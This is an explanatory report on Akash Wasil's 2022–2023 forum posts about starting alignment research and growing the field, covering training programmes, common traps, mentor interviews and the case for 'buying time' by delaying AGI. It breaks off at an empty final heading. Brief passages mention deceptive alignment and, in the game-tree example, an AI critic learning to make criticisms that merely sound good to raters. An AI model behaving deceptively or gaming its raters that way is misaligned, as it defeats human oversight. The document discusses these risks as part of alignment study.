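# Akash Wasil's early posts on entering and building the field of AI alignment

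## What were these posts, and whom were they written for?

Akash Wasil is an AI safety and AI policy researcher. Between April 2022 and February 2023 he published posts on how to start out in AI alignment research, and on how the field could find, train and pay more people. He posted them on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, and on the EA Forum, the main message board of effective altruism. Members of that movement try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Most of the posts are short lists of traps, projects, resources or exercises, and some have long threads of replies.

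Wasil posted in 2022 under his own first name, "Akash", and commenters addressed him by it. Archived pages from mid-2024 still show that name, but later copies, including those of old posts, show "Orpheus16". The EA Forum's copy of *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (2022) lists "Akash" as its author, while *Leveling Up* (2023), a collection on the related Alignment Forum, lists the same post under "Orpheus16". Readers who see the second version first could easily think he began under a pseudonym.

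AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, even when the systems become very capable. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Field-building brings people, training, money and institutions into AI safety, and the people who do it may not be researchers themselves. Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches or passes human ability across most tasks. They matter a good deal to career advice because a doctorate of five or six years would take up at least half the time before such systems arrive for someone who expects them within a decade, but only about a tenth for someone who expects them in fifty years.

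Two other terms describe ways of thinking that Wasil wanted to encourage. An inside view is a model of a problem that a person has worked out for themselves instead of deferring to others. A theory of change is the series of steps by which a project is meant to reach its final goal.

Wasil came to AI alignment from psychology. He had studied at Harvard, begun a doctorate in clinical psychology at the University of Pennsylvania, and spent a summer as a research fellow at the Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing. He had also been active in effective altruism's student groups. *Six Takeaways from EA Global and EA Retreats* (Wasil, 2021) draws lessons from one of the movement's large conferences and four retreats for student organisers. This background probably explains why the later posts focus on motivation, habits and whom people talk to, with little mathematics.

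In 2021, Wasil thought the movement had plenty of money for people who wanted to start projects but very few managers or mentors to supervise them. It therefore needed people who could direct themselves. Alignment research had the same imbalance in 2022, and much of what he wrote makes most sense as advice for people who were unlikely to get a supervisor.

### What a newcomer found in 2022

The field was small, though nobody in these discussions had an exact count. In the comments on *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), which Wasil wrote with two colleagues, a reader named Linch recalled an estimate of perhaps 300 alignment researchers and guessed that 30,000 people were working on capabilities. Another reader, Max Clarke, thought the number of people pushing the frontier was more like 30 in alignment and 3,000 in capabilities.

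These were guesses in a comment thread, but later figures support the first one reasonably well. *Field Building Analysis*, citing a 2025 study of the field's growth, reports that AI safety has about 1,100 full-time staff, 600 of them in technical work, and that the number of technical staff has grown by 21 per cent a year since 2020. At that rate, there would have been roughly 340 technical staff in 2022.

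*Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about* (Wasil, 2022) described AGI Safety Fundamentals as the most common starting point for newcomers. This reading course, normally taken over eight weeks, introduced the main arguments about AI risk and the main lines of research. A follow-on course, Alignment 201, was new that year. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals* later published audio versions of readings from Alignment 201. Wasil is thanked for edits in one of them, an essay on worst-case thinking in alignment, so he was already helping with other people's introductory material.

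In March 2022, mariushobbhahn wrote in *There should be an AI safety project board* that the field had become much more accessible over the previous few years. A beginner could read the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, work alone through research exercises by Richard Ngo, join a supervised project at AI Safety Camp, or ask questions in a Slack group. Finding a project after the course was harder. The organisation Effective Thesis could match bachelor's and master's students with supervisors, but mariushobbhahn doubted that it could do the same for doctoral students or people coming from industry.

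Several training programmes had sprung up to fill this gap. In his resources post Wasil listed seven, which differed mainly in what they expected people to know already:

| Programme | What it offered, and to whom |
|---|---|
| SERI MATS | Alignment research with a mentor |
| Refine | Conceptual research, with an emphasis on independent thinking |
| Remix | Work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour |
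| MLAB | Advanced training in machine learning |
| ML Safety Scholars | Machine learning for beginners |
| Philosophy Fellowship | A place for graduate students and PhDs in philosophy |
| PIBBSS | A route in for social and natural scientists |

SERI MATS, now called MATS, is the most important programme for the rest of this report because Wasil later interviewed its mentors. In *AI Safety field-building projects I'd like to see* (2022), Wasil described it as an apprenticeship that assigned each junior researcher to a more senior one. The programme was still new when *Probably good projects for the AI safety ecosystem*, written after a 2022 conference in Berkeley, raised the idea of a London version, but only once MATS had fixed the bugs in its "beta versions".

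The apprenticeship model also limited how many newcomers could be trained. A commenter on the field-building post had asked a MATS organiser whether a rival programme could open at MIT. The organiser replied that only one of the two could survive, since only about 15 people were then capable of that kind of mentoring. Wasil agreed that mentors were scarce but thought there were more than that, because researchers with moderate experience could already take on juniors, much as senior graduate students supervise undergraduates. Even if he was right, a newcomer could not count on getting a mentor.

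Money was easier to get, at least until November. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within effective altruism, paid people to learn the subject as well as to carry out finished proposals, and Wasil estimated that an application often took one or two hours. *My suggestions on beginner steps in AI alignment* illustrates what such a grant made possible. Its author received money to work out how to contribute, left a job as a data scientist, and was advising other beginners after about 75 hours in the field.

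Funding then became scarcer. *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* had offered projects, mentorship and money to would-be field-builders in July 2022. On 11 November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose Future Fund had been making grants in this area, filed for bankruptcy. The next day the hub's organiser stopped hiring, citing "the new funding situation", and the hub had closed by February 2023. Some of Wasil's advice about applying for grants was therefore written when grants were easier to get than they were when many people read it.

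Many people did not know about the money even while it lasted. *Three Reflections from 101 EA Global Conversations* (Wasil, 2022) covers roughly 101 one-to-one talks at three conferences in Oxford, Boston and London. Wasil had recently moved to Berkeley, where he lived with people learning alignment research and worked in an office where others argued about timelines and research agendas all day. At the conferences he met more than 30 people interested in AI safety or in building the movement around it, more than ten of whom were already giving it a large part of their time. Yet many, including some who had put in over 100 hours, had not come across people, ideas and grants that were common knowledge in Berkeley.

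Wasil illustrated the point with "Alice", an invented student who has taken several machine learning classes and is about to spend her summer on a professor's project that has little to do with AI safety. She has not heard of what was then the field's best-known open problem, or of its standard readings, and has not thought of applying for a grant and studying independently. He concluded that Alice was choosing without knowing her options, not that she should drop her plans.

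This is one person's impression, and Wasil said his count of conversations could be off by ten either way. The impression has some support from a commenter at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, who replied that its advisers met many people with the same needs. Everyone Wasil spoke to had already made it to a conference, and people with no such contacts would presumably have known less.

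### The posts in order

The main posts follow one another over ten months, most of them packed into the autumn of 2022.

- **25 April 2022:** *Three Reflections from 101 EA Global Conversations*, on what people at the conferences did not know, did not consider and did not write down.
- **11 September 2022:** *AI Safety field-building projects I'd like to see*, a list of 11 projects.
- **27 September 2022:** *7 traps*, with Thomas Larsen, on mistakes that new researchers make.
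- **Late October 2022:** *Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about*, a guide to courses, programmes, grants and exercises, last updated in February 2023.
- **5 November 2022:** *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, with Larsen and Olivia Jimenez.
- **12 November 2022:** *Ways to buy time*, the sequel, with a list of possible interventions.
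- **14 February 2023:** *Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers* (2023), based on interviews with seven current or former SERI MATS mentors.

In the posts, "buying time" meant work intended to delay dangerous AI or make AI companies more cautious, so that safety researchers would have more time.

The seven posts were written for different readers. *7 traps*, the resources guide and the mentor interviews are for people who want to do alignment research and have barely begun. The field-building list has a much narrower audience. Wasil warned that its projects were not for just anyone, and that he had unusually well-qualified people or teams in mind. The two November posts are for people already in the field, both researchers and community-builders, and call for some of them to change what they are doing. Within weeks, the posts went from advice on how to become an alignment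 researcher to an argument that more alignment researchers should be doing something else.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied to *7 traps* that many alignment experts seemed to assume every newcomer was in their early twenties and had no expertise. He suggested that people who arrive after a successful career elsewhere would avoid several of the traps but fall into different ones, such as believing that their old discipline holds the answer. He admitted he had done this himself. His objection is fair, since the programmes of 2022 already included places for philosophers and natural scientists.

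### The *Leveling Up* sequence

On 15 February 2023, the day after the mentor interviews appeared, Wasil gathered the posts for researchers into *Leveling Up*, a sequence (the forum's term for an ordered set of posts). It is for "junior alignment researchers", meaning people with roughly zero to two years of experience, and leaves out the field-building list and both posts on buying time.

Wasil described the selection as cherry-picked and mostly his own writing, though he wrote or co-wrote only six of the 11 pieces. These are *7 traps*, the resources guide, the interviews, a "cheat sheet" on alignment organisations (with Larsen), a set of heuristics for choosing research projects (with a co-author who posts as danesherbs), and an overview of promising work by junior researchers. The overview gave beginners something to compare themselves with besides the work of the field's best-known researchers.

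Four of the other five posts are by people with their own standing in the field, and one is by a newcomer. John Wentworth contributed principles for running alignment projects, Abram Demski a field guide to doing research, and Buck Shlegeris the essay on worst-case thinking. Larsen and Eli Lifland surveyed what everyone in technical alignment was doing and why. The newcomer, Shoshannah Tekofsky, recorded her first ideas in *Naive Hypotheses on AI Alignment* before the standard literature could shape them. Wasil recommended the same exercise in his resources post.

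Wasil deliberately left subject knowledge out of the sequence. He wrote that the pieces deal with frames, tools and "ways of thinking", and he sent readers to AGI Safety Fundamentals and Alignment 201 for content. A reader of all 11 posts would learn how to choose a project, which organisations existed and what mentors hoped to see, but would still need to learn machine learning elsewhere, along with the linear algebra and calculus that, according to his resources post, nearly everyone in the field recommended. This was sensible, because the courses already covered the arguments. He added to them because he hoped newcomers would, in the words of the epigraph he took from Demski, "help actually solve the problem, not just follow directions".

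## What did he tell new alignment researchers to do, and did readers agree?

Wasil told beginners to get through the introductory material quickly and start producing their own ideas before absorbing everyone else's. Most readers who commented liked this advice. Those who objected thought he undervalued long training or the study of human beings.

### The suggested route

*Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about* begins with AGI Safety Fundamentals, which Wasil told people to finish in one to four weeks instead of eight. According to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the round that opened in February 2023 took about four hours a week, or roughly 32 hours before a final project. Finishing in four weeks would take about eight hours a week, and finishing in one would be close to a full-time job. Wasil said people should still leave time to reflect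 and write.

He also worried that a popular course like this one could lead everyone who took it to think the same way, and that researchers were already coming up with the same ideas. He often suggested a few weeks of something different, such as studying one respected researcher's agenda in depth or writing down which claims in a well-known essay seemed wrong.

After that, Wasil gave newcomers three options. The first was independent research, which was the easiest to start and had the least structure. He usually recommended at least one or two weeks of it with little outside contact, so that people had to form their own opinions before established researchers' ideas anchored them. Then they could visit AI safety hubs and look for "sparring partners". The second option was a programme inside the field, such as MATS. The third was the ordinary route of online courses, internships, research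 unrelated to alignment, or graduate school, which he qualified with "depending on your timelines". He wrote that anyone unsure whether to apply for a grant should apply, and he offered to answer messages from people who could not decide.

Readers pointed out gaps in the list. One wanted to add the internship at CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley. Geoffrey Miller was struck that advice on aligning AI "with human values" had so much on AI and so little on values, which the behavioural and social sciences had studied for decades. He suggested books by the psychologists Steven Pinker, Jonathan Haidt and Stuart Ritchie. Another reader replied that the field was far from needing a description of human values, because it was still working out how to avoid deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim. Miller answered that if alignment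 was so far off, nobody should be advocating more AI research, and that "deceptive" means little without an account of what genuine alignment would look like.

Miller's argument is strong if the aim is an AI that acts on humanity's values in general, but weaker if the aim is an AI that reliably does what its users intend, because that requires much less theory of what people value. Still, a few psychology books would have added little to a beginner's reading, and it is odd that a former doctoral student in psychology left them out.

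Some readers wanted to reuse the list. One asked to add it to Stampy, a volunteer-run collection of questions and answers about AI safety, where others could keep it up to date. Wasil agreed.

### The exercises

The guide ends with ten exercises, nearly all of them written. Three give a good idea of the rest.

The first is to write down naive hypotheses about how to solve alignment. Wasil thought many people find it easier to come up with certain kinds of new ideas before reading the literature, because other people's categories are hard to ignore afterwards.

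Another is to ban a familiar term and see how one's thinking changes. Someone who bans "reward", for instance, has to replace "the AI wants reward" with "training made high-scoring outputs more likely", and may then notice that the new wording leaves open whether the AI wants anything.

The third exercise is for people who already have a problem to work on. They imagine having solved it, then ask what happens next and how that brings aligned AI closer. Wasil asked established researchers almost the same question while trying to form an inside view of their agendas. It was one of four questions he asked nearly everyone, and the one he would have chosen if he could ask only one. He was generally impressed when people had a coherent answer, and he wasn't looking for a right one.

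*7 traps* recommends a version of the first exercise for one person or a few friends, called an "alignment game tree". The players propose a solution, break it, patch it and go round again. A newcomer's first attempt might run like this:

1. **Proposal:** People rate an AI's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
2. **Break:** Raters can reward only what looks right to them. On a question they cannot check, a convincing wrong answer scores as well as a correct one.
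3. **Patch:** A second AI points out mistakes to the raters.
4. **Break:** If the raters' verdicts also train the second AI, it will learn to make criticisms that sound good.
5. **Patch:** Train the second AI only on problems with known answers.
6. **Break:** The answers that matter most are ones nobody knows yet, and skill on solved problems may not carry over.

None of these ideas is new, and Wasil and Larsen expected a beginner's solutions would probably be poor. But the newcomer has now seen each version fail for much the same reason, which is that people cannot reliably judge work they do not understand. Researchers call the search for a way around this problem "scalable oversight". Someone who has run into the problem on their own will find it easier to tell whether a scalable oversight paper deals with it.

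### The seven traps

Wasil and Larsen said they often saw these mistakes in new researchers, and sometimes in experienced ones.

| Trap | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| Believing they must be up to date on the literature before contributing | Write down ideas early, and read alongside |
| Pursuing a proxy goal, such as getting better at machine learning | Keep the final goal in mind, and be wary of spending months on a project without a theory of change |
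| Assuming they are dumb when they do not understand something | Consider that the text may be unclear or wrong, and ask for an explanation fit for a bright high school student |
| Rarely challenging the ideas of authority figures | Treat what they read as claims, and the field's standard categories as models |
| Ending a disagreement by saying that people have different intuitions | Ask where the intuition comes from and turn it into a hypothesis |
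| Working on a senior researcher's agenda without knowing how it would help | Try to solve the whole alignment problem, and note which barriers keep coming up |
| Spending years on mathematics and computer science, or on degrees in them | Learn linear algebra, multivariable calculus, probability and basic machine learning well, and the rest as it comes up |

Most of the traps involve deferring too much. One example in the post is the split between outer alignment (choosing a training objective that captures what people want) and inner alignment (getting the trained system to pursue that objective). Newcomers hear the two terms and start working on one without realising that the split is only somebody's model. The post also treats "solve inner alignment" as a proxy goal. A reader named Sharmake replied that a complete solution to inner alignment would make the rest far easier, if not trivial.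 That may be true, but a newcomer should be able to make that argument before spending a year on inner alignment.

Larsen had nearly made the mistake of following someone else's agenda. The post's two examples are Circuits, which tries to trace the computations inside neural networks, and Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty. In a testimonial on MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, he writes that without the programme he would have been studying Infra-Bayesianism on his own because he liked maths, with no inside view of which parts of alignment mattered.

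The advice on proxy goals and degrees drew the sharpest criticism. Guy Raveh argued that useful innovations, especially in new fields, had come from people with a wide and deep education that took years to acquire, and from scattered research that did not necessarily have a distant final goal. He asked how the authors knew that their advice would create a productive field, and not just people who vaguely resembled researchers already thought successful. He pointed out that many of those researchers had doctorates. He also argued that since nobody was close to solving alignment, being able to engage with their work might not be worth much.

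Refine, a programme on Wasil's list that was just ending, gives Raveh some support. It aimed to create researchers with radically different agendas of their own, but Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five participants in the first cohort met that aim. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and two were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. The organiser partly blamed recruitment, because advertising on effective altruist and rationalist sites had drawn people who were alike in many ways. Five people are too few to settle the matter, and there is at least one counterexample. While at MATS, Jesse Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training, and he helped to start a new research agenda on it, developmental interpretability.

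One reader of *7 traps* suggested that human-level AI might be only two or three years away, which would leave little time for the education Raveh had in mind.

Wasil and Larsen argued against long study by claiming that a person can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in about six months to a year. Alex HT asked how people should do this. The post names four subjects to learn well but gives no reading plan and no examples of people who had managed it. The claim is believable for 2022, because the field had only a few hundred technical researchers and a short literature, and because learning what others have found is easier than adding to it.

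The post ends by warning that people can overcorrect for each trap, for example by never learning any relevant mathematics. Its section on proxy goals similarly warns that someone who insists on a complete account of a project's impact before starting may never start. These warnings are fair, but readers must work out for themselves which way they lean, and being told they can skip the mathematics may appeal most to the people already most likely to do so.

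Wasil later published more practical advice on choosing projects, taken from a conversation with Dane Sherburn, a former MATS scholar. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) lists questions to ask before starting. Several are meant to limit what is lost if the project fails, such as whether feedback will arrive within the first week and how easy the project would be to leave. Another is whether the work could increase the risk from AI by making it more capable. The first on the list is whether there is a believable story in which the project reduces that risk. A reader asked for an example of such a story, which the post does not give.

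### What mentors said they valued

By February 2023, Wasil could draw on interviews as well as his own impressions. As a contractor for MATS, he had asked the seven mentors open questions about the summer and autumn 2022 cohorts, such as who their most promising scholars had been, what had impressed them, and what most scholars lacked.

He grouped the answers under five qualities. The first was endurance, because many scholars became discouraged when their first one or two research directions failed, while the best stayed curious even without a clear direction. The second was resourcefulness when stuck, which included reading around the problem, emailing people and asking other scholars for help. The third was having strong, concrete models of AI safety, though mentors disagreed about how to acquire them. Some stressed thinking about the problem for a long time, and one said there was no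 substitute for working closely with a mentor who already had such models. The fourth was skill with machine learning and language models, which mattered most to mentors who studied those models. The fifth was communication, especially explaining results and obstacles in a short meeting.

Wasil was surprised at how often motivation, mental health and social skills came up, and wondered whether his training in psychology had led him to prompt such answers. But mentors often mentioned these topics among their first three points, even when he asked very open questions. Junior people, by contrast, tended to tell him they were not smart enough or had no PhD. He hoped the findings would encourage them, since he thought people could improve all five qualities at least somewhat.

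Mentors also said that scholars undervalued reading, and a commenter who knew the MATS cohorts was consistently surprised by how little they read. This seems to conflict with the advice to start before knowing the literature. The two are compatible if that advice was about when to read, not how much, but a beginner who had seen only *7 traps* could easily have read too little.

One reader objected that mentors might be uncomfortable saying their better scholars were simply smarter, even if it was true. Wasil replied that he had listened for more polite versions, such as better judgement or research taste, and had rarely heard them. The closest common answer was that the better scholars had strong models of AI safety. Another commenter thought four of the five qualities were strongly correlated with being smart.

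A third, who had supervised machine learning researchers for about eight years, sided with Wasil. He would nearly always hire someone in the top tenth on two or three of these qualities over someone with a world-class olympiad result who was at or below the 70th percentile on them. He made an exception for some formal and theoretical work, and he assumed that every candidate could earn above-average grades in a science degree at a good university.

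That assumption matters because the mentors were comparing people who had already got into a selective programme, among whom differences in raw ability may be small enough for persistence to stand out. MATS's current admissions process, which gives every applicant a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, fits this reading. According to an unsigned analysis of its summer 2026 selection, MATS ranks applicants to its experimental track by research skills (50 per cent), technical execution (35 per cent) and soft skills (15 per cent). The interviews are useful to someone who already has a mentor, but much less useful to someone trying to get one. They also cover only seven mentors from a single programme, which is limited evidence for claims about the whole field.

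Wasil suggested that programmes could teach some of this directly, for example what to do when stuck or how to lead a meeting with a mentor. Several readers replied that a PhD teaches much of this. One with inside experience partly agreed, writing that people with doctorates are much stronger than average at most of these skills, but that PhD programmes often teach them by putting students in stressful, confusing situations without much help. A former doctoral student had learned them only in the months after leaving, though largely by reflecting on the PhD. These accounts suggest that a doctorate builds the qualities mentors wanted, but slowly and with some harm to mental health. That weakens the case against degrees in *7 traps*, which counts the years they take but leaves out what people learn besides mathematics.

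### What a newcomer would find in 2026

The standard first step has changed. The team behind AGI Safety Fundamentals became BlueDot Impact, which now recommends starting with its course *AGI Strategy*. The course takes 25 hours, spread over five days or five weeks, and covers where AI development is heading and what people could do about it. People who want to do technical work can then take BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, which takes 30 hours and also comes in a six-day version. The main provider therefore now offers the fast pace Wasil recommended, though an eight-week AI Safety Fundamentals reading group was still running at MIT in spring 2026. The larger change is that beginners now study strategic questions, including governance, before choosing technical research.

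Some of the programmes on Wasil's list have fared better than others. Refine never ran a second cohort, and its organiser pointed people to MATS, which has grown a great deal. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, and has seven tracks, including policy and biosecurity. PIBBSS is now called Principles of Intelligence but still uses the old name for its fellowship. *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* invites researchers from fields as varied as ecology and media studies to spend three months in Cape Town, and is aimed mainly at people with doctorates. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, is based on the teaching material of MLAB, the advanced machine learning course, according to a former student's notes.

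*Announcing the MATS Residency* also partly addresses Miller's point about people who arrive in mid-career, by offering experienced people a separate route. The residency's winter intake starts in early 2027.

Researchers following Wasil's advice on grants will need to apply somewhere other than the Long-Term Future Fund. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund is shutting down because its managers want to do other work. The fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, also accepts applications from individuals at any time, and mostly makes grants of less than $150,000.

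Places in training programmes are harder to get than funding. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 offers in summer 2026. That summer ARENA received 571 applications, and 26 people finished the course, according to the *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report*. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working towards one, so a newcomer who skipped graduate school on the advice of *7 traps* would now be competing with many people who went.

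The best figures on what became of Wasil's original readership are in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), which covers the first four cohorts, including those his mentors had taught. Of the 72 alumni who replied (46 per cent of the total), 78 per cent said they were working on alignment. People who had left the field had less reason to reply, and if none of the others worked on alignment, the true share would be about 36 per cent. More recent figures are similar. MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that around 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups. One founder is Marius Hobbhahn, who complained in March 2022 that beginners could not find projects. He joined MATS that winter and now runs Apollo Research, a safety research organisation.

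None of these figures has a comparison group, and many of these people might have entered the field anyway. In ARENA's report, for example, six of the 26 graduates had full-time safety jobs lined up at the end of the course, but all six had secured them before it began. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* also lists three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities, which Wasil distinguished from alignment. Two of them were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a language model.

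## What did he ask community builders to work on, and why did it change?

Wasil's requests to community builders came out of roughly 101 conversations he had at conferences in spring 2022. At first he mostly wanted them to find capable people and help them become alignment researchers. By November he wanted many of the builders, and about half of the researchers, to work on delaying dangerous AI instead.

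### Three reflections

The first of the *Three Reflections from 101 EA Global Conversations* concerned people with no links to the hubs. To help them, Wasil often asked after a conversation who else the person should talk to, then put them in a group chat.

He also thought people chose from too few options. In his example, an invented student called "Bob" runs a university group and plans to keep running it full-time after graduating. Wasil asks what an imaginary community builder, free to go anywhere, could do to have the most impact, and Bob comes up with something ambitious. Wasil then suggests supporting groups at MIT or in India, or running a worldwide alignment competition, and Bob objects that he knows nothing about any of these. Wasil wanted him to think seriously about them for 10 to 60 minutes before ruling them out, though he did not claim that Bob would be good at them.

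The last reflection was about writing. At least ten times, someone described a project or career decision they had thought through in some detail but not written down. Wasil found that writing made his own ideas more concrete, and that some people are much better at criticising a document than a conversation. He also admitted that he generally took people more seriously once they had written something.

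### The 11 projects

Several of the projects Wasil proposed that September would do the same things on a larger scale. His "superconnectors", for example, would attend conferences and run retreats to find promising people, introduce them to mentors and give them grants.

The global talent search had two possible aims. The first was to find a few people who might have the ability of Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the field's best-known researchers, but had never heard of alignment or did not know how to get involved. The second was to recruit 1,000 full-time researchers a little below that level, if the field needed them, which would have roughly tripled its size. Wasil thought each aim called for a separate programme, and he imagined attracting people through contests, workshops and fellowships. The EA Forum copy of his list names Olivia Jimenez as the colleague considering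 the project with him.

For training, he wanted something like a bigger MATS, with more workshops to help people form an inside view and a sense of which research is worth doing. He thought MATS might grow into this, but he also hoped to see competitors.

Another project was outreach to experienced researchers. A team would read research in fields such as mathematics, decision theory and philosophy, pick out promising people, work out how to approach them, and support anyone who decided to switch to alignment. The organiser of the AI Safety Field Building Hub, which was already doing some of this, replied that most people would not be a good fit for this work, because experienced researchers have status hierarchies and a culture that outsiders do not see at first.

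Wasil was more tentative about China. He had heard that effective altruism's leaders neglected it because they did not understand the country and could not judge different kinds of outreach there. He therefore proposed a group of researchers fluent in Mandarin who would study Chinese AI and ask whether outreach was a good idea. They might run careful pilots, but only after that research.

The other projects were shared offices and events for researchers, prize contests on parts of the alignment problem, and better writing for the public. He was less excited about the final three projects, which were an organisation to train operations staff, an academy for young generalists, and a service to make leading researchers more productive. By November he and his co-authors were about to launch one such prize contest, the AI Alignment Awards, which offered up to $100,000 for progress on two open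 problems.

Wasil wanted unusually able teams. He also warned that some projects could do harm, and he strongly encouraged people to consult experienced researchers and community builders before trying anything big, even if they ended up disagreeing with the advice. The first step could still be small, because he used "organisation" to mean one to three people who might test an idea in a few weeks.

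One commenter on LessWrong objected that competent people were already trying almost everything on the list, and that most readers would do better to join them. On the EA Forum, another commenter pointed to Vael Gates's outreach to researchers and to two groups working in China, Concordia and Tianxia. Wasil replied that people see one or two projects in an area and assume it is covered. He expected that if three to seven teams worked on a problem, zero to two would succeed. He said these numbers were only intuition, but the hub's closure within five months shows how quickly a gap could reopen. A rival hub might have closed too, since funding was the problem.

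The MATS organiser also claimed that there were too few mentors for a rival programme. Wasil replied that some programmes, such as Refine, needed fewer mentors, and that others drew on different audiences, such as philosophers. He thought that in five years a different programme might dominate, or MATS might look completely different.

So far no rival has displaced MATS, which the podcast *Into AI Safety* says has grown from a small pilot into one of the field's leading talent pipelines. But a programme of its present size can hardly depend on the 15 or so mentors the organiser counted. The organiser may have been right that mentors were scarce in 2022, but the shortage did not last.

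### The argument for buying time

Wasil based the September list on the assumption that getting talented people into technical research was one of the best ways to make AI safer. He wrote in the post that if he was wrong, it was probably because he was undervaluing work that could give researchers more time, such as AI governance or outreach to the leaders of AI companies. He planned to think about this over the following weeks.

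Eight weeks later, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez announced that they had changed their minds. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, within 5 to 15 years, and thought current approaches to alignment were unlikely to work. Until then they had nearly always encouraged technical people to work on the core of the alignment problem. Now they thought more of those people should ask how to delay AGI, make AI companies more worried, and give them clear steps to take in response.

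Their main reason was that delaying AGI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year, while doing alignment research for a year adds only one person's work. On the EA Forum, a commenter called Emrik wrote that no single sentence had ever changed their mind so much or so fast, but later edited the comment to say they had become substantially less optimistic.

A rough calculation, which is not from the post, illustrates how much delay would be enough. It uses Linch's guesses of 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 capabilities researchers, and assumes that everyone within each group contributes equally and that progress depends on how many people are working.

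- **Delay needed:** One person-year shared among 300 researchers is 1/300 of a year each, or about 1.2 days.
- **Work to offset:** Holding back 30,000 people's progress by 1/300 of a year means offsetting 100 capabilities researchers for a year.

A delay of 1.2 days sounds easier to achieve than cancelling out the work of 100 people. Max Clarke's guesses of 30 and 3,000 for the sizes of the two groups raise the delay to about 12 days, but the figure of 100 people stays the same because it depends only on the ratio between the groups.

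Linch had used the same ratio to argue that a person would need to be about 100 times better at buying time than at research. Emrik replied that the number of capabilities researchers cancels out, since it makes both kinds of work less likely to succeed. Linch disagreed, because AI companies would gladly adopt a cheap alignment technique, whereas holding off on building AGI goes against their interests, and persuading them to do so gets harder as more people want to build it. Linch is right about persuading people one by one, but the plan looks better if a single decision, such as a company delaying a model, affects hundreds of researchers at once.

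Larsen and colleagues also argued that the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, while people varied less in their ability to buy time. A typical MATS scholar could probably write a paper demonstrating a known problem in a real system, but probably could not come up with a new research agenda. They thought 6 to 12 months of trying to solve alignment would often show whether someone had a chance of being among the best. They recommended that those who did continue and that the rest buy time for them.

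This makes the calculation more favourable. If ten of the 300 researchers were each worth 50 median ones, a median researcher would break even by delaying AGI for about half a day, which means offsetting the work of about 38 capabilities researchers for a year.

The post also distinguishes between time gained now and time gained at the end. Suppose a test reveals dangerous behaviour just before a company releases a very advanced model, and the company stops and warns its competitors. Researchers would then know more than they do now about the problem and the system they had to align, and there would probably be more of them. They might also have AI assistants, which the authors thought could make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable. A commenter, Mau, replied that the phrase "buying time" blurs this distinction. If cautious companies slow down now, they may use up the lead that would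 have let them pause later.

In the post's summary, the authors recommend that 40 to 60 per cent of alignment researchers work on buying time, up from about 20 per cent, along with 20 to 40 per cent of community builders, up from about 10 per cent. Early commenters quoted figures from the closing section, which uses the midpoints of these ranges. There, the share of researchers working directly on alignment would fall from 80 to 50 per cent, and the share of builders doing typical community-building from 90 to 70 per cent. In a field of 300 researchers, about 90 would have to switch.

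One commenter doubted the starting figure and guessed that, under such a broad definition, close to half the field was already buying time, including most people who worked on safety inside AI companies. They also noticed that the skills listed for buying time were largely those of a good experimental researcher, and alignment needs such people too.

### What the work would involve

A week later, *Ways to buy time* set out seven kinds of work. The authors thought the most important were direct outreach to people building AGI, demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and events that bring alignment and AGI researchers together. One or two very good teams could probably run all the events, while five or more teams could work on demonstrations.

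Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, went through the list in a long comment. He expected people to do about half of it badly, which he thought would do more harm than good. He thought the way to do the other half was to join the safety or governance teams at AI companies.

| Kind of work | How it might buy time | Shah's view |
|---|---|---|
| Direct outreach | Makes people building AGI more worried | Probably harmful on a large scale |
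| New resources | Ties abstract arguments to experiments | Good from the roughly 20 people who can argue the case soundly |
| Demonstrations of failure | Show the danger in real systems | Probably harmful on a large scale, because the most viral example would dominate |
| Breaking alignment proposals | Shows companies that their plans may fail | Little effect, or makes the field look confused |
| Coordination events | Build trust and lead to joint projects | Safety teams inside companies already do this better |
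| Support for company safety teams | Helps them push for caution | Good, but people should join the teams |
| Safety standards | Slow research and reduce racing | Good, but outsiders do not know what is feasible |

Shah had some evidence for his pessimism. He had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on AI alignment, and only two gave one that he did not find clearly flawed. He pointed out that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, seemed to do what its users wanted when it could, and asked why a larger version would not do the same. Many had no good answer. He feared that mass outreach could slow AI only by spreading false beliefs about why it was dangerous.

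Another commenter replied that a general sense that AI risk is real has value even when the arguments are poor, but conceded that the average attempt at direct outreach would probably do slight harm. The commenter also came to agree that none of this work could make good use of many people. Shah's test was informal, and he was the only judge, but its result is a serious problem for a plan that depends on many ordinary researchers explaining alignment well.

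### Could the plan backfire?

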